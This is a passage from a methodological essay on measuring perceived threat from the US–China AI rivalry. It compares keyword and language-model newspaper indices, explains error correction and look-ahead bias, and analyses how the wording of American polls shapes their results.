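An article counts if it names both countries and contains at least one topic word and one tension word anywhere in the text. The search covers seven American newspapers. An earlier version, described in *US–China Tensions* (Rogers, Sun and Webster 2021), used ten. For each newspaper and month, the researchers divide the number of qualifying articles by the total number of articles. They then scale the newspapers' series to the same variability, add them together and set the average at 100. In the 2024 paper,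 the index runs from January 1993 to September 2023.

The US–China tension index jumped when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the two countries' aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, and during the tariff disputes of 2019. It has stayed above its long-run average since 2015. It peaked in March 2020, when the two governments blamed each other for the coronavirus, a dispute unrelated to AI.

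#### What the researchers checked it against

Rogers and colleagues compared the index with several things that do not come from newspapers.

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of American companies' earnings calls that discuss tension with China, quarterly, 2008–2023 | 0.735 |
| Share of words about China in State of the Union addresses, 2000–2024 | 0.72 |
| Share of bills in Congress that are hostile to China, from 2000 | 0.62 |
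| Share of United Nations votes on which the two countries differ, 1993–2022 | 0.70 |

These checks improve greatly on the Georgetown count, which its makers did not compare with anything outside the news. For the check based on bills, the researchers classified 2,067 bills by hand. But several of the series rise after 2015, which may account for much of the correlation. The comparison with earnings calls is also not fully independent, because it uses the same list of tension words, though it counts them only when they appear within ten words of "China", "Chinese" or "Beijing".

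Placebo indices, which apply a similar search to America's relations with other countries, give better evidence that the trend is specific to China. A general growth in alarming language would have raised all of these indices. Instead, the Japan index falls over the period, and its correlation with the China index is −0.45. The correlations for Canada and the United Kingdom are 0.26 and 0.34. Only the index for Russia, another strategic rival, comes close to tracking the China index, with a correlation of 0.55.

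The index also rises when Rogers and colleagues divide by articles that mention China rather than by all articles, so growing interest in China does not fully explain the increase. This version correlates with the original at 0.86. They also measure how many tension words the average qualifying article contains, which is closer to the strength of alarm than to its frequency. That series correlates with the main index at only 0.52, so the number of articles about tension and the intensity of their language are related, but either can change considerably without the other.

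The US–China index and the GPR are almost uncorrelated (0.005). The GPR rose sharply after September 11, 2001 and during the war on terror, when US–China tension was low. A researcher who used the GPR to measure fear of China would therefore mostly be measuring events in the Middle East.

#### How AI enters the tension index

The word list has no term for AI, but its topic words include "intelligence", "technology" and "export". "Intelligence" appears among military terms and presumably refers to spying, but it also matches "artificial intelligence". The stem "autonom", which suits articles about Tibet, also matches "autonomous weapons". These unintended matches matter less because the list has more than 150 topic words, and Rogers and colleagues obtained a nearly identical series without the topic words. In effect, the index counts articles that mention both countries and contain at least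 one tension word.

The tension words are therefore decisive, but some of them, such as "issue", "challenge" and "oversight", also appear in plenty of friendly articles. The list also includes "ban" with any ending. If the search ran as printed, this would match "bank", and the sentence "A Chinese bank opened an office in Washington" would count as evidence of tension. Rogers and colleagues tried excluding articles about sport, the arts, disasters and other unrelated subjects, and the results correlated with the main index at about 0.9 or higher. This suggests that those subjects do not distort the index much, but it does not test the effect of ordinary business news.

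This index would count two of the three test sentences, the one about sanctions and the one about generals, because "sanction", "warn" and "war" are tension words and "weapon" is a topic word. It would leave out the sentence about officials who fear losing an arms race, because neither "fear" nor "race" is on the tension list. That sentence would have qualified if it had called China a "rival" and spelled out "artificial intelligence".

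Rogers and colleagues also divide their index into actions and uncertainty, much as the GPR separates acts from threats. They class "sanction", "ban" and "tariff" as action words, and "threat", "warn" and "rival" as uncertainty words. A report of new sanctions therefore adds to the *threats* part of the GPR but to the *actions* part of the US–China index. Treating sanctions as actions fits ordinary usage better, and is a good starting point for anyone who wants to separate fear of China's AI from news of what governments have done about it.

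The index measures reasonably well how often leading American newspapers report friction with China, and a series on AI fears ought to be compared with it. If the two were almost the same, the AI series would add little to general newspaper coverage of the relationship. But the index does not measure how much of the tension is about AI. Adding "artificial intelligence" as a fourth condition would give a first approximation, although the researchers' checks on the original index would not carry over to the new series. An article about US–China tension can mention AI as the cause of a dispute, or merely as the business of a company affected by it.

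### The AI Uncertainty Index

The AI Uncertainty Index measures economic uncertainty about AI, not the perceived threat of an arms race, although its name seems the closest to that subject. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, tracks how often newspapers connect AI with doubt about the economy, including jobs, wages, productivity and the cost of regulation. The *AI Uncertainty Index* page of ESCoE, the British research centre that publishes the index, also describes its subject as uncertainty about AI's potential economic effects.

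Reyes starts with articles that the news archive Factiva tags as being about AI, and keeps those from 20 American, British and other European outlets. He removes editorials, commentary, interviews and press releases. This avoids the advertising that inflated the Georgetown count, but it discards the opinion pages, where writers argue most openly about whether China is a danger.

An article must then contain a word from each of three lists. The AI list includes "machine learning", "ChatGPT", "DeepSeek" and company names such as Nvidia. The economic list includes "growth", "job" and "wage", and the uncertainty list includes "risk", "volatile" and "unpredictable". For each outlet, Reyes divides the number of qualifying articles each month by the total number the outlet published that month. He divides this share by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, so that outlets with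 erratic coverage don't dominate. He then averages the results across outlets and scales the index so that its mean for 2016–2022 is 100.

The index rose sharply after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI that October, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It barely moved when the pandemic struck in 2020. Its correlations with four established measures of economic, policy and stock market uncertainty lie between −0.2 and 0.2, which Reyes takes as a sign that it measures something distinct. The low correlations show that the index differs from general economic anxiety, but it could still largely follow the amount of news about AI, because all four measures concern the wider economy.

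Its audit is also narrower than the GPR's. Reyes read 120 random articles to confirm that his software had correctly separated one article from the next and recorded details such as the date. He also read the articles behind the largest jumps to identify the events that had caused them. Neither check measures how often the search wrongly counts an ordinary article as one about AI uncertainty.

None of the three test sentences would enter this index, because none contains an economic word. An article on autonomous weapons, however alarming it is, would count only if it also mentioned something like jobs or growth. The index does include coverage of rivalry between states when that rivalry has economic consequences. The articles behind the jump in January 2025 described DeepSeek as a turning point in global AI competition and discussed American export controls, but they also covered the fall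 in Nvidia's share price and the prospect of cheaper AI. Because the index is a single number, we cannot use it to distinguish readers' fear of China from investors' fear for Nvidia. The sentence "DeepSeek puts growth at American chip makers at risk" would satisfy all three lists, although the harm it describes is a loss of business to a competitor.

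## Indices built by language models that read the articles

The keyword indices miss officials' fears of losing an AI arms race because "race" is not on their lists. A language model can classify such fears as descriptions of a threat without a list. Two groups of economists have used language models to classify millions of newspaper articles by the international tension they report. Their methods would also apply to the AI rivalry, which neither group set out to measure, but would produce many of the same errors.

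### How the AI-GPR index works

Iacoviello and Tong released the AI-GPR index in March 2026. They kept the keyword index's definition of geopolitical risk but replaced the word search with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The index is built from articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the *Chicago Tribune* and has a value for every day since 1960.

A search first selects articles that contain at least one of 37 terms, such as "military", "weapon", "sanction", "crisis" or "treaty". About 4.6 million of the 8.5 million articles pass. The filter is deliberately loose, since the model can later give an irrelevant article a score of zero.

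The model then receives the headline and the first 2,000 characters, roughly 300 to 350 words. Iacoviello and Tong cut the text to save money, reasoning that reporters put the most important facts first. They instruct the model to judge only by what the article states or strongly implies, and to use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Content of the article |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | No geopolitical risk |
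| 0.2–0.4 | Minor tensions, diplomatic disputes or isolated incidents |
| 0.4–0.6 | Significant tensions, regional conflicts or a moderate risk of escalation |
| 0.6–0.8 | A serious risk of major war or escalation, or active terrorist threats |
| 0.8–1.0 | An imminent or new war, or a critical threat to international stability |

Films, books, anniversaries and obituaries score zero unless they mention current risks. These instructions replace the keyword index's excluded words.

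For each day, Iacoviello and Tong add up the scores and divide by the number of articles that the three newspapers published, including those that failed the filter. They then scale the result so that it averages 100 over 1985–2019:

index = 100 × (sum of the day's scores ÷ all articles that day) ÷ average of this ratio, 1985–2019

If the newspapers publish 400 articles in a day and the scores add up to 24, the ratio is 0.06. If the long-run average ratio is 0.05, the index stands at 120. Because the formula adds scores, five articles at 0.2 count as much as one at 1.0, so the daily figure alone does not show whether many articles mentioned minor disputes or a few reported a coming war. Wars that have begun and wars that people expect both get the highest scores, so unlike the keyword index, this index does not separate threats from acts.

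### Checks on the scores

To test the model against human judgment, Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 articles themselves using the same instructions. Their scores and the model's have a correlation of 0.81 and agree on whether an article contains any geopolitical risk in 91.6 per cent of cases. Of the 315 articles to which the model gave a positive score, they found no geopolitical risk in 42, a false-positive rate of 13.3 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the keyword index. The model had given all 42 low scores of 0.2 or 0.4.

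The model also found about 86 per cent of the articles that the human reader marked as positive. Iacoviello and Tong's figures imply that the keyword search finds about half of the relevant articles, somewhat more than the earlier estimate of four in ten. The comparison is loose because the model's lowest positive scores cover milder tension than the keyword audit did.

Iacoviello and Tong also checked the method's consistency by running the model again on the same articles, and about 98 per cent of the scores were identical. Scores from the full text correlated at 0.93 with those from the first 2,000 characters, but were higher on average (0.153 against 0.129), presumably because some articles mention risks only further down. Scoring only the opening could matter more for AI than for war, since a long feature on a technology company may not mention the rivalry with China until its tenth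 paragraph.

The AI-GPR and a keyword index built from the same three newspapers have a daily correlation of 0.69, so each accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. The AI-GPR is smoother, and rises in it are associated with somewhat larger falls in share prices than rises in the keyword index are. Iacoviello and Tong take this as a sign that the AI-GPR contains less noise, though it explains only 0.4 per cent of the variation in weekly returns.

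The whole exercise cost about $450, or a hundredth of a cent per article. At that rate, scoring all 8.5 million articles would cost about $850, so the word filter is hardly necessary.

### How an AI arms race would score

The filter can miss articles about an AI arms race because its 37 terms do not include "race", "arms", "rival", "threat" or "export control". Of the three sentences used earlier to test the keyword indices, the ones about sanctions and generals would reach the model. The one about officials who fear losing an AI arms race would reach it only if a word such as "military" appeared elsewhere in the article.

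Iacoviello and Tong checked how many relevant articles their filter missed by having the model score 2,000 articles that had failed it. Only 0.9 per cent received a positive score. Across the archive, that rate implies about 35,000 missed articles, which is few compared with the 1.2 million that received positive scores. But CSET found only 1,702 uses of the competition frame in 7.9 million articles, so the filter could miss much of the coverage of an AI race without visibly affecting the result of this check.

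Even an article about AI that reached the model would probably score low, because the upper half of the scale requires something close to war, and most warnings about AI concern a gradual loss of military or economic advantage. A reader might find such a warning very alarming and still have to rate it as "minor tensions".

The model then classifies articles that score above 0.5 a second time, naming up to five countries in each. Iacoviello and Tong explain in their presentation of the index that each country is given a role: initiator (the country that launched or triggered a hostile action), respondent (its direct object) or spillover (a country that suffers side effects). The results include a monthly series for China and the United States in each direction. The Bank of Spain has also built country-pair indices, but it used keywords instead of a language model.

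The 0.5 threshold in these series would exclude most articles about technological rivalry, and the roles describe who acted rather than who is afraid. For example, American senators may worry about what China might do with AI in ten years before China has launched any hostile action. The index's website says it measures risk "as perceived in the news", but Iacoviello and Tong publish no series that separates officials' fears from those of companies or reporters.

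### The European Central Bank's index

In *Measuring geoeconomic tension*, a European Central Bank working paper from July 2026, Ioannou, Prioriello and Durrani separate military from economic tension. They used 19.7 million articles from French, German, Italian and Spanish newspapers, most of them from 1999 to 2025. They chose newspapers in the local languages because an index of risk in France based on American newspapers records how Americans see France.

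They first used subject tags in the Factiva archive to remove most irrelevant articles. A small language model, EuroBERT, then estimated the probability that each remaining article concerned international tension, and they kept articles that scored above 0.6. Finally, the larger GPT-4o confirmed or rejected each of these articles and labelled its type.

An article is "geopolitical" if it concerns armed conflict, terrorism, alliances or military build-ups. It is "geoeconomic" if it concerns a state using economic means against another, such as sanctions, tariffs, export controls or energy supplies. An article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine is geopolitical, and one on the sanctions that followed is geoeconomic. The model gives every article one of these labels and also assigns each geoeconomic article to trade, energy, finance or technology. The index for a label is its share of all articles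 in the database that month. The model does not rate severity, so an article on a mild dispute counts as much as one on a grave dispute.

Separating the two series matters because the geopolitical series has a correlation of 0.60 with the original GPR, while the geoeconomic series has one of only 0.37. The geoeconomic series reached its highest point after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and peaked again with the American tariff announcements of April 2025. On trade, however, the language model produced much the same result as a word list, since the trade series has a correlation of about 0.9 with an older keyword index of trade policy uncertainty. Reporters have written about tariffs in stable terms for decades, but the vocabulary of the AI rivalry is newer and changes faster, so a language model has more to add there.

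The technology series is probably the closest thing to a published index of the AI rivalry, because the model's instructions give artificial intelligence as an example of geoeconomic technology. But they also list "military-industrial production, technology or employment" under geopolitical tension. An article about AI weapons fits both descriptions, and the model has to assign it to one. An article on chip export controls could likewise go under trade or technology.

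The working paper's example of a technology article, from the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, criticised American controls on the export of AI chips to China and warned of billions in losses. The article is about the rivalry, but the harm Huang expects is to Nvidia's sales and comes from his own government. Disputes between allies also count. Much of the geoeconomic tension of the early 2010s came from euro area governments arguing over debt, so a transatlantic dispute about AI regulation could raise the technology series.

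Ioannou and colleagues print sample articles for each label but do not report how often GPT-4o's labels match human readers' labels. This comparison is the most important check for the AI-GPR.

### Judgments that nobody can inspect

Anyone who reads the GPR's word list can see that "racing" disqualifies an article, but a language model has no such list to check. Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *The Measurement Revolution?* that a model's judgments result from interactions among millions or billions of learned parameters, and that examining these generally does not reveal what the model is measuring. Iacoviello and Tong concede that their method is less transparent than keywords, but reply that the instructions are public and that anyone can compare a sample of the scores with the articles.

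This defence is reasonable if people actually make the comparison. Near-identical scores on repeat runs do not show that the scores are accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlate at 0.86 to 0.90 with those of three other models, but all four come from OpenAI. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, warn that leading models learn from similar text and tend to make errors on the same items. Researchers building an index of the AI rivalry should at least compare scores from an American model and a Chinese one, since each might reflect its own country's view of who threatens whom.

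Another problem is that the instructions are easy to change. Carlson and Dell cite a replication of 21 published studies in which rewording the prompt could make almost any hypothesis appear statistically significant. A researcher who tried ten prompts and published only the most dramatic chart could mislead readers without falsifying anything. Dell and Rambachan recommend defining the concept precisely and then testing the scores against that definition. Publishing the results from several wordings would also help readers see how much the trend depends on the wording.

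Companies also withdraw old models, which prevents others from extending a series with the model used to build it. Iacoviello and Tong found that the average score on the same 1,050 articles was 0.10 with GPT-4o and 0.17 with GPT-5-mini. An index that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini would jump by about 70 per cent with no change in the news. Rescoring the whole archive with the new model avoids the jump and costs only a few hundred dollars.

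### A model that knows what happened next

GPT-4o-mini was trained on text written long after most of the articles it scored. Its training data include many accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis ended, although it rates reports from October 1962, and cover the export controls of 2022, although it rates a 2017 article on China's plan to lead the world in AI. This hindsight could raise the score of a warning that later seemed justified, or lower the score of a fear that came to nothing.

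Economists call this look-ahead bias, and it is more serious for perceived threat than for most other subjects because the score should reflect what people expected at the time, not what happened later. The instruction to use only what the article states should reduce the problem, but Iacoviello and Tong do not test whether it does. They show that the model's scores correlate about equally well with their human scores in every decade, at between 0.78 and 0.85. However, the human reader also knew how the Cold War ended, so this comparison cannot detect a bias that both sets of scores share.

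Hindsight also cannot influence a model's scores for events that happened after its training. For GPT-4o-mini, these include the alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025. A comparison of 2017 with 2025 would therefore be uneven, because hindsight may have influenced the 2017 scores but could not have influenced those for 2025.

For new articles, a simple remedy is to have people label a sample in the month of publication, before anyone knows the outcome. For old ones, a researcher could remove names and dates and see whether the scores change, or use a model whose training data predate the articles. Neither method is perfect. For example, an article about a Chinese program that beats the world's best Go players is easy to date even with the date removed.

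### Bias that drifts, and how to correct it

As with the Georgetown count, errors distort the trend only if their rate changes over time. GPT-4o-mini's average score in the audit was about 30 per cent higher than the human average (0.132 against 0.101), but scaling the index to 100 would remove this excess if it were the same percentage every year.

Carlson and Dell propose a correction that works even when the model is poor. People label a random sample of the articles, and the researcher uses the difference between their labels and the model's to adjust the average for all articles:

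corrected average = model's average for all articles + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model classifies each article about AI by whether it expresses fear of another state, and people read 500 of these articles chosen at random from each of two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all articles about AI | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| People, sample of 500 | 8.0% | 9.4% |
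| Model, same 500 | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Correction | +1.6 points | −1.0 point |
| Corrected share | 7.6% | 8.0% |

The model's figures show fear rising by half, but the corrected figures rise only slightly. In the first year the model missed some warnings, and in the second it counted some business stories as warnings. The correction also adds uncertainty. If people and the model disagree on about 5 per cent of the articles, each year's correction has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so even the small remaining rise could be due to chance.

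The sample can give some articles a higher chance of selection than others. Articles about fear of another state's AI are rare, so readers checking a plain random sample of all news would spend most of their time on irrelevant articles. They could instead read one in ten articles that mention AI and China and one in a hundred of the rest, as long as they count each error in the first group ten times and each error in the second a hundred times. But every article must have some chance of selection. Carlson and Dell criticise the common practice of checking only articles that contain certain keywords, because it gives no information about errors in the others. Checking articles from a single period likewise gives no information about errors in other periods.

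Applying the correction to the original GPR indicated that the keyword index substantially understated geopolitical risk. Iacoviello and Tong answer that their model avoids this problem in the first place because it gives a positive score to 15 per cent of all articles, while the keywords select 3.3 per cent. They add that its agreement with human scores is stable, so there can be little drift.

The reply is persuasive about missed articles but less so about drift in the model's scores. The correlation within each decade would stay the same even if the scores were 10 per cent too high in the 1960s and 50 per cent too high in the 2020s. Comparing the average human and automatic scores in each decade would settle the matter, but Iacoviello and Tong do not report this comparison. Their 1,050 articles average about 16 a year, too few to correct the scores for individual years.

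Carlson and Dell suggest starting with a couple of hundred carefully labelled texts and adding more if the estimates are too noisy. Even with a large sample, publishing an index in real time means assuming that the model's errors have not changed since people last checked them. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, so if the labelling instructions don't distinguish attention to an arms race from fear of one, the corrected index will mix the two as well.

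### A design for an AI race index

An index of the perceived threat from an AI arms race would need to record more about each article than either existing index does. It could start with a fixed set of newspapers and no press releases. The model would read every article in full, since important views often appear near the end, and answer four questions about each one that concerns AI and relations between states:

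- Which state is the source of the danger, and which would suffer?
- Do people fear the harm, or has it happened?
- Whose view does the article report, and from which country?
- How severe is the harm, in that person's view?

Severity needs a scale suited to the subject. A score of 0 could mean that the speaker denies any danger, 0.2 the loss of a commercial or scientific lead, 0.4 economic pressure, 0.6 lasting damage to a country's economy or defences, 0.8 a serious attack and 1.0 a national catastrophe. An article that reports several views would produce several records. Within each article, only the highest score for each combination of source, target, status and type of speaker would count, so that long articles would not dominate the index.

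Three invented articles show how this would work. In one, an American senator warns that China could use AI to disable American satellites in a war. In another, the United States bans further sales of AI chips to China, and Chinese officials say the ban is crippling their industry. In the third, an American professor argues that the AI arms race with China is a myth.

| Article | Source → target | Status | Whose view | Severity |
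|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | China → United States | Feared | American legislator | 0.8 |
| Chip ban | United States → China | Happened | Chinese government | 0.6 |
| Myth | China → United States | Feared | American academic | 0 |

The professor's article adds nothing to this index's sum because the professor sees no threat, but the Georgetown count would include it as another use of the competition frame.

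Suppose these are the only relevant articles among the 10,000 the newspapers published that month, which is close to the average monthly output of the three AI-GPR newspapers. American fear of Chinese AI is then (0.8 + 0) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00008. If the average in the base period is 0.00005, the index for the month is 100 × 0.00008 ÷ 0.00005 = 160.

The chip ban belongs in a separate series for Chinese complaints about American acts. Its value there is 0.6 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00006 before scaling. Adding this to the value for the senator's warning would produce a higher number that measured neither country's fear. The Chinese series would also need Chinese newspapers, because an American paper prints only the Chinese complaints its reporters consider newsworthy.

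A month with four warnings of severity 0.2 would also have an index of 160. Publishing the number of warnings and their average severity beside the index would let readers distinguish widespread mild concern from a single grave warning.

The human check would be the hardest part. Suppose people read a random half of the articles that the model classified as relevant, including the one about satellites, and rate the senator's warning at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Each article they read had a one-in-two chance of selection, so the difference of −0.2 counts double. If they find no other errors, this one disagreement lowers the month's sum from 0.8 to 0.4 and its index from 160 to 80. With so few relevant articles, researchers would have to check all of them or correct the index by year rather than by month. They would also need to read a sample of the articles that the model dismissed as irrelevant,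 where a single missed warning could change the total even more.

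## What polls of the American public ask and find

Pollsters can ask citizens directly about their fears, while a news index records only the fears that newspapers print. American pollsters have asked about the AI rivalry with China many times since early 2025, but few of their questions are about fear. Most concern which country is ahead, whether the United States needs to lead, or what Americans would give up to stay ahead. The results can seem contradictory. In one poll, 72 per cent of Americans rated the importance of leading at 6 or more out of 10. In another, only 43 per cent called it extremely or very important, and in a third, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in question wording and answer options.

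### Which country is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between June 22 and 28, 2026. Thirty-six per cent said that China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and 12 per cent said the reverse. Another 18 per cent said the two were about equally advanced, and 33 per cent were not sure. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists "Not sure" as an answer, separate from refusals.

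Without the "not sure" option, a pollster might well report that most Americans think China leads, because 55 per cent of the two-thirds who gave an opinion put China ahead (36 ÷ 66). This assumes that the unsure would divide like everyone else, which another Pew result makes doubtful. AI chatbot users were less often unsure than non-users (28 against 38 per cent), but 36 per cent of each group put China first. More of the users instead chose the United States or a tie.

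Americans are less optimistic when asked about the future. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology and national security think tank, 15 per cent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of the Soviet Union in space. Some of the gap must come from the difference between the questions, since it is easier to believe that one's country is ahead today than to be confident that it will be ahead in ten years.

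### How important it is to lead

In Pew's survey, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent called it not too or not at all important. The research institute RAND had asked 2,000 Americans a similar question in spring 2025, using a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent chose 6 or more.

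The two headline figures suggest that the wish to lead fell by 29 points in little more than a year. But RAND also published the share of respondents who chose each number, so readers can use a different cutoff.

| RAND, spring 2025 | Share | Pew, June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | Extremely important | 22% |
| 9 or 10 | 44% | Extremely or very important | 43% |
| 6 or more | 72% | At least somewhat important | 77% |
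| 5 or more | 85% | | |

The share who chose 9 or 10 is almost the same as Pew's 43 per cent, and 6 or more is closer to Pew's "at least somewhat". The apparent fall could therefore be due entirely to the organisations' different cutoffs. The similar figures don't prove that opinion was stable either, because nobody knows which number a person who says "very important" would have picked. A numbered scale also lets people without an opinion choose the middle. Thirteen per cent of RAND's respondents chose 5, the midpoint, and some of them may have been unsure.

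All these answers assume that there is a lead worth having. American Compass (2026), a group that campaigns for a complete ban on selling AI chips to China, let respondents reject that premise. It worked with the polling firm YouGov, which surveyed a sample of 1,000 matched to American registered voters between May 1 and 5, 2026. In answer to a question about winning the AI race with China, 32 per cent said it was very important, 18 per cent somewhat important and 10 per cent not important. Another 25 per cent chose "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress", and 15 per cent were not sure. (The group's summary puts the share who think winning important at 54 per cent, but its chart adds up to 50.)

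Half is well below Pew's 77 per cent. The extra option is a likely reason, although the phrase "winning the AI race" may also put off people who would like their country to lead. The option is flawed because it combines two views, that there is no race and that everyone gains. A respondent who rejects the idea of a race but expects AI to do harm has no suitable answer.

In Pew's breakdown by sex and party, the groups more likely to say that China is ahead in AI were less likely to consider American leadership important. Women were more likely than men to say that China is ahead (41 against 31 per cent) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36 against 50 per cent). Democrats and people who lean Democratic differed from Republicans in the same way, both on whether China is ahead (43 against 30 per cent) and on the importance of American leadership (34 against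 54 per cent). If the public's views moved closer to those of women or Democrats, the share saying that China is ahead would rise and the share calling American leadership important would fall, so a chart of "concern about the AI race" based on only one of these questions could show either trend.

### Fear of harm from another state

Gallup and SCSP came closer to measuring perceived threat by asking about an attack. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within the next two decades, including 43 per cent who thought it very likely. The belief was common across demographic groups, but men, Republicans and older people were more optimistic than others about AI's effect on national security in general.

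The question behind the 87 per cent figure is easy to agree with, because it covers twenty years, "foreign governments" could mean any of them, and a respondent might count a minor hack as an attack. Someone who expects frequent small intrusions gives the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe. The figure also has little room to rise, so growing fear would appear in later surveys mainly as a shift from "somewhat" to "very likely".

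The polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,076 registered voters a similar question on February 13–15, 2025, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 43 per cent thought it very likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States, the same share as in Gallup's survey. But only 33 per cent chose "somewhat likely", compared with Gallup's 44, and 12 per cent said they didn't know or had no opinion. The wording also differed in that ARI's question began by telling respondents that adversaries could use AI for cyberattacks, espionage, surveillance and attacks on infrastructure, which put particular dangers in their minds before they answered.

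A question can also group hostile states with other sources of danger. For ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters in May 2026 whether they worried that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans. Forty-three per cent were very concerned and 40 per cent somewhat concerned. The combined 83 per cent would include someone who worries only about criminals, so it is not an estimate of how many Republicans fear another state.

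American Compass avoided both problems by naming China and asking separately about six dangers of its progress in AI: hacking, surveillance, superintelligence, military uses, manufacturing and biological research. Respondents rated each from 1 (not concerned) to 4 (very concerned). The generations ranked the dangers in much the same order, but older people were far more worried overall. The generational samples are small, with 122 members of Generation Z (born in 1997 or later) and 43 people born in 1945 or earlier.

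Unlike these polls, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) records both how likely people think a harm is and how bad they think it would be. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to rate how likely it was that an AI arms race would lead to direct military conflict between the United States and China "in the next decade or two". They then used a second slider, from negligible to catastrophic, to rate how such a conflict would affect society.

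An analyst who has both answers can multiply likelihood by severity, much as Singer multiplied capability by intent. The analyst has to multiply each person's answers before averaging across people. Suppose one person gives war an 80 per cent chance and rates its severity at 20 out of 100, while another gives it a 20 per cent chance and rates its severity at 80. The expected harm is 16 for each person, and so is the average. Multiplying the average likelihood (50 per cent) by the average severity (50) would give 25, which is higher than either person's expected harm.

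Both sliders started at 0, so a respondent who left them there would appear to have no fear, and one who moved them without much thought might stop too low. Another two paired questions do not match, since the first is about the chance of a shift in world power that favours authoritarianism and the second is about the impact of "losing an AI race". The war question also does not specify who would be to blame. Someone who thinks the United States would start the war expects harm from the rivalry, but not necessarily from China.

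### The same voters, 23 per cent unconcerned and 7 per cent unconcerned

ARI's February 2025 poll shows how much the choice of answers can matter, because the same voters answered two versions of nearly the same question. The first version opened with the statement that China had brought its latest models level with American ones. Respondents then had to choose one of three views:

- that China's advances "threaten to undermine U.S. national security and make us less safe" (47 per cent);
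- that China "could overtake the U.S. economy, hurting U.S. businesses and eliminating American jobs" (30 per cent);
- "I am not concerned about Chinese advancements in AI" (23 per cent).

Two questions later, respondents said how concerned they were that China's advances could threaten national security. Forty-six per cent were very concerned, 28 per cent somewhat, 12 per cent slightly and 7 per cent not at all, while 7 per cent had no opinion.

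The unconcerned made up 23 per cent of voters in the first version and 7 per cent in the second. At least 336 of the 472 people who had said they were not concerned must have given a different kind of answer when given more options. They need not have changed their minds. "Slightly concerned", "not at all concerned" and "no opinion" together come to 26 per cent, which is enough to account for everyone who had picked the unconcerned statement. In the first version, people with little or no worry had to choose between a dramatic statement and a flat denial.

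The forced choice also understated concern about security. In the graded version, 1,546 voters were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to national security, but only 976 had chosen the security statement. So at least 570 people, more than a quarter of the sample, were worried about security but had picked something else, in most cases presumably the economy. Respondents could not choose both, so the 47 and 30 per cent are not separate camps, one afraid of Chinese power and the other of Chinese competition.

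Offering two concerned answers and only one unconcerned answer also biases the total, because a respondent who picked at random would count as concerned two times in three. The bias may have had little effect, since the total of 77 per cent is close to the 74 per cent who were very or somewhat concerned in the graded version, but that agreement could be chance. The effect of the opening statement is harder to discount, because voters read that China had caught up and this influenced their answers to every later question. A pollster cannot remove that influence afterwards.

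Many of these voters, like the Pentagon's Emil Michael, were both confident and worried. More felt optimistic (47 per cent) than concerned (34 per cent) about their country's ability to compete globally in technology, but 74 per cent were worried about China's AI as a security threat.

### Fear of AI or fear of China

RAND's survey also asked how concerned respondents would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were almost identical to those on American leadership, with 38 per cent giving a 10 and 72 per cent giving 6 or more. But the two questions do not seem to measure the same attitude. RAND compared the answers with how familiar people said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, education and generation, those more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more or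 less worried about Chinese leadership.

RAND infers that many Americans want the US to lead in AI because they see promise in the technology, and that they dislike the prospect of China leading because of their view of China in general. If so, the concern question would produce similar answers about any important technology, and a series built on it would track relations with China more than developments in AI. For example, a trade war or a spy balloon might change the answers more than a new AI model would.

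The result fits that reading but does not establish it. The caption to RAND's chart describes a slight positive relation between familiarity and concern, presumably too weak to tell from chance. The larger problem is that RAND measured familiarity with ChatGPT rather than fear of AI, and people can be terrified of autonomous weapons whether or not they use chatbots. RAND would have needed to measure fear of AI directly to learn whether it contributes to fear of Chinese leadership. The relation is not weak merely because concern was already near the top of the scale, since the importance ratings were just as high and did rise with familiarity.

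*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States. Those who saw AI as beneficial were much more willing to accept its use by the military. Those who saw AI as risky were also more willing, though the researchers had expected them to be less so. One possible explanation is that people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous want their own side to have it. Fear of AI would then be part of the arms race attitude, though support for military AI is not itself a measure of fear.

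A pollster could separate the two fears by randomly varying the country and the technology. Each respondent would see one of four versions of RAND's question, in which either China or Japan becomes the world leader in either AI or electric cars. Suppose average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, were as follows.

| | AI | Electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| China leads | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Japan leads | 4.0 | 3.5 |

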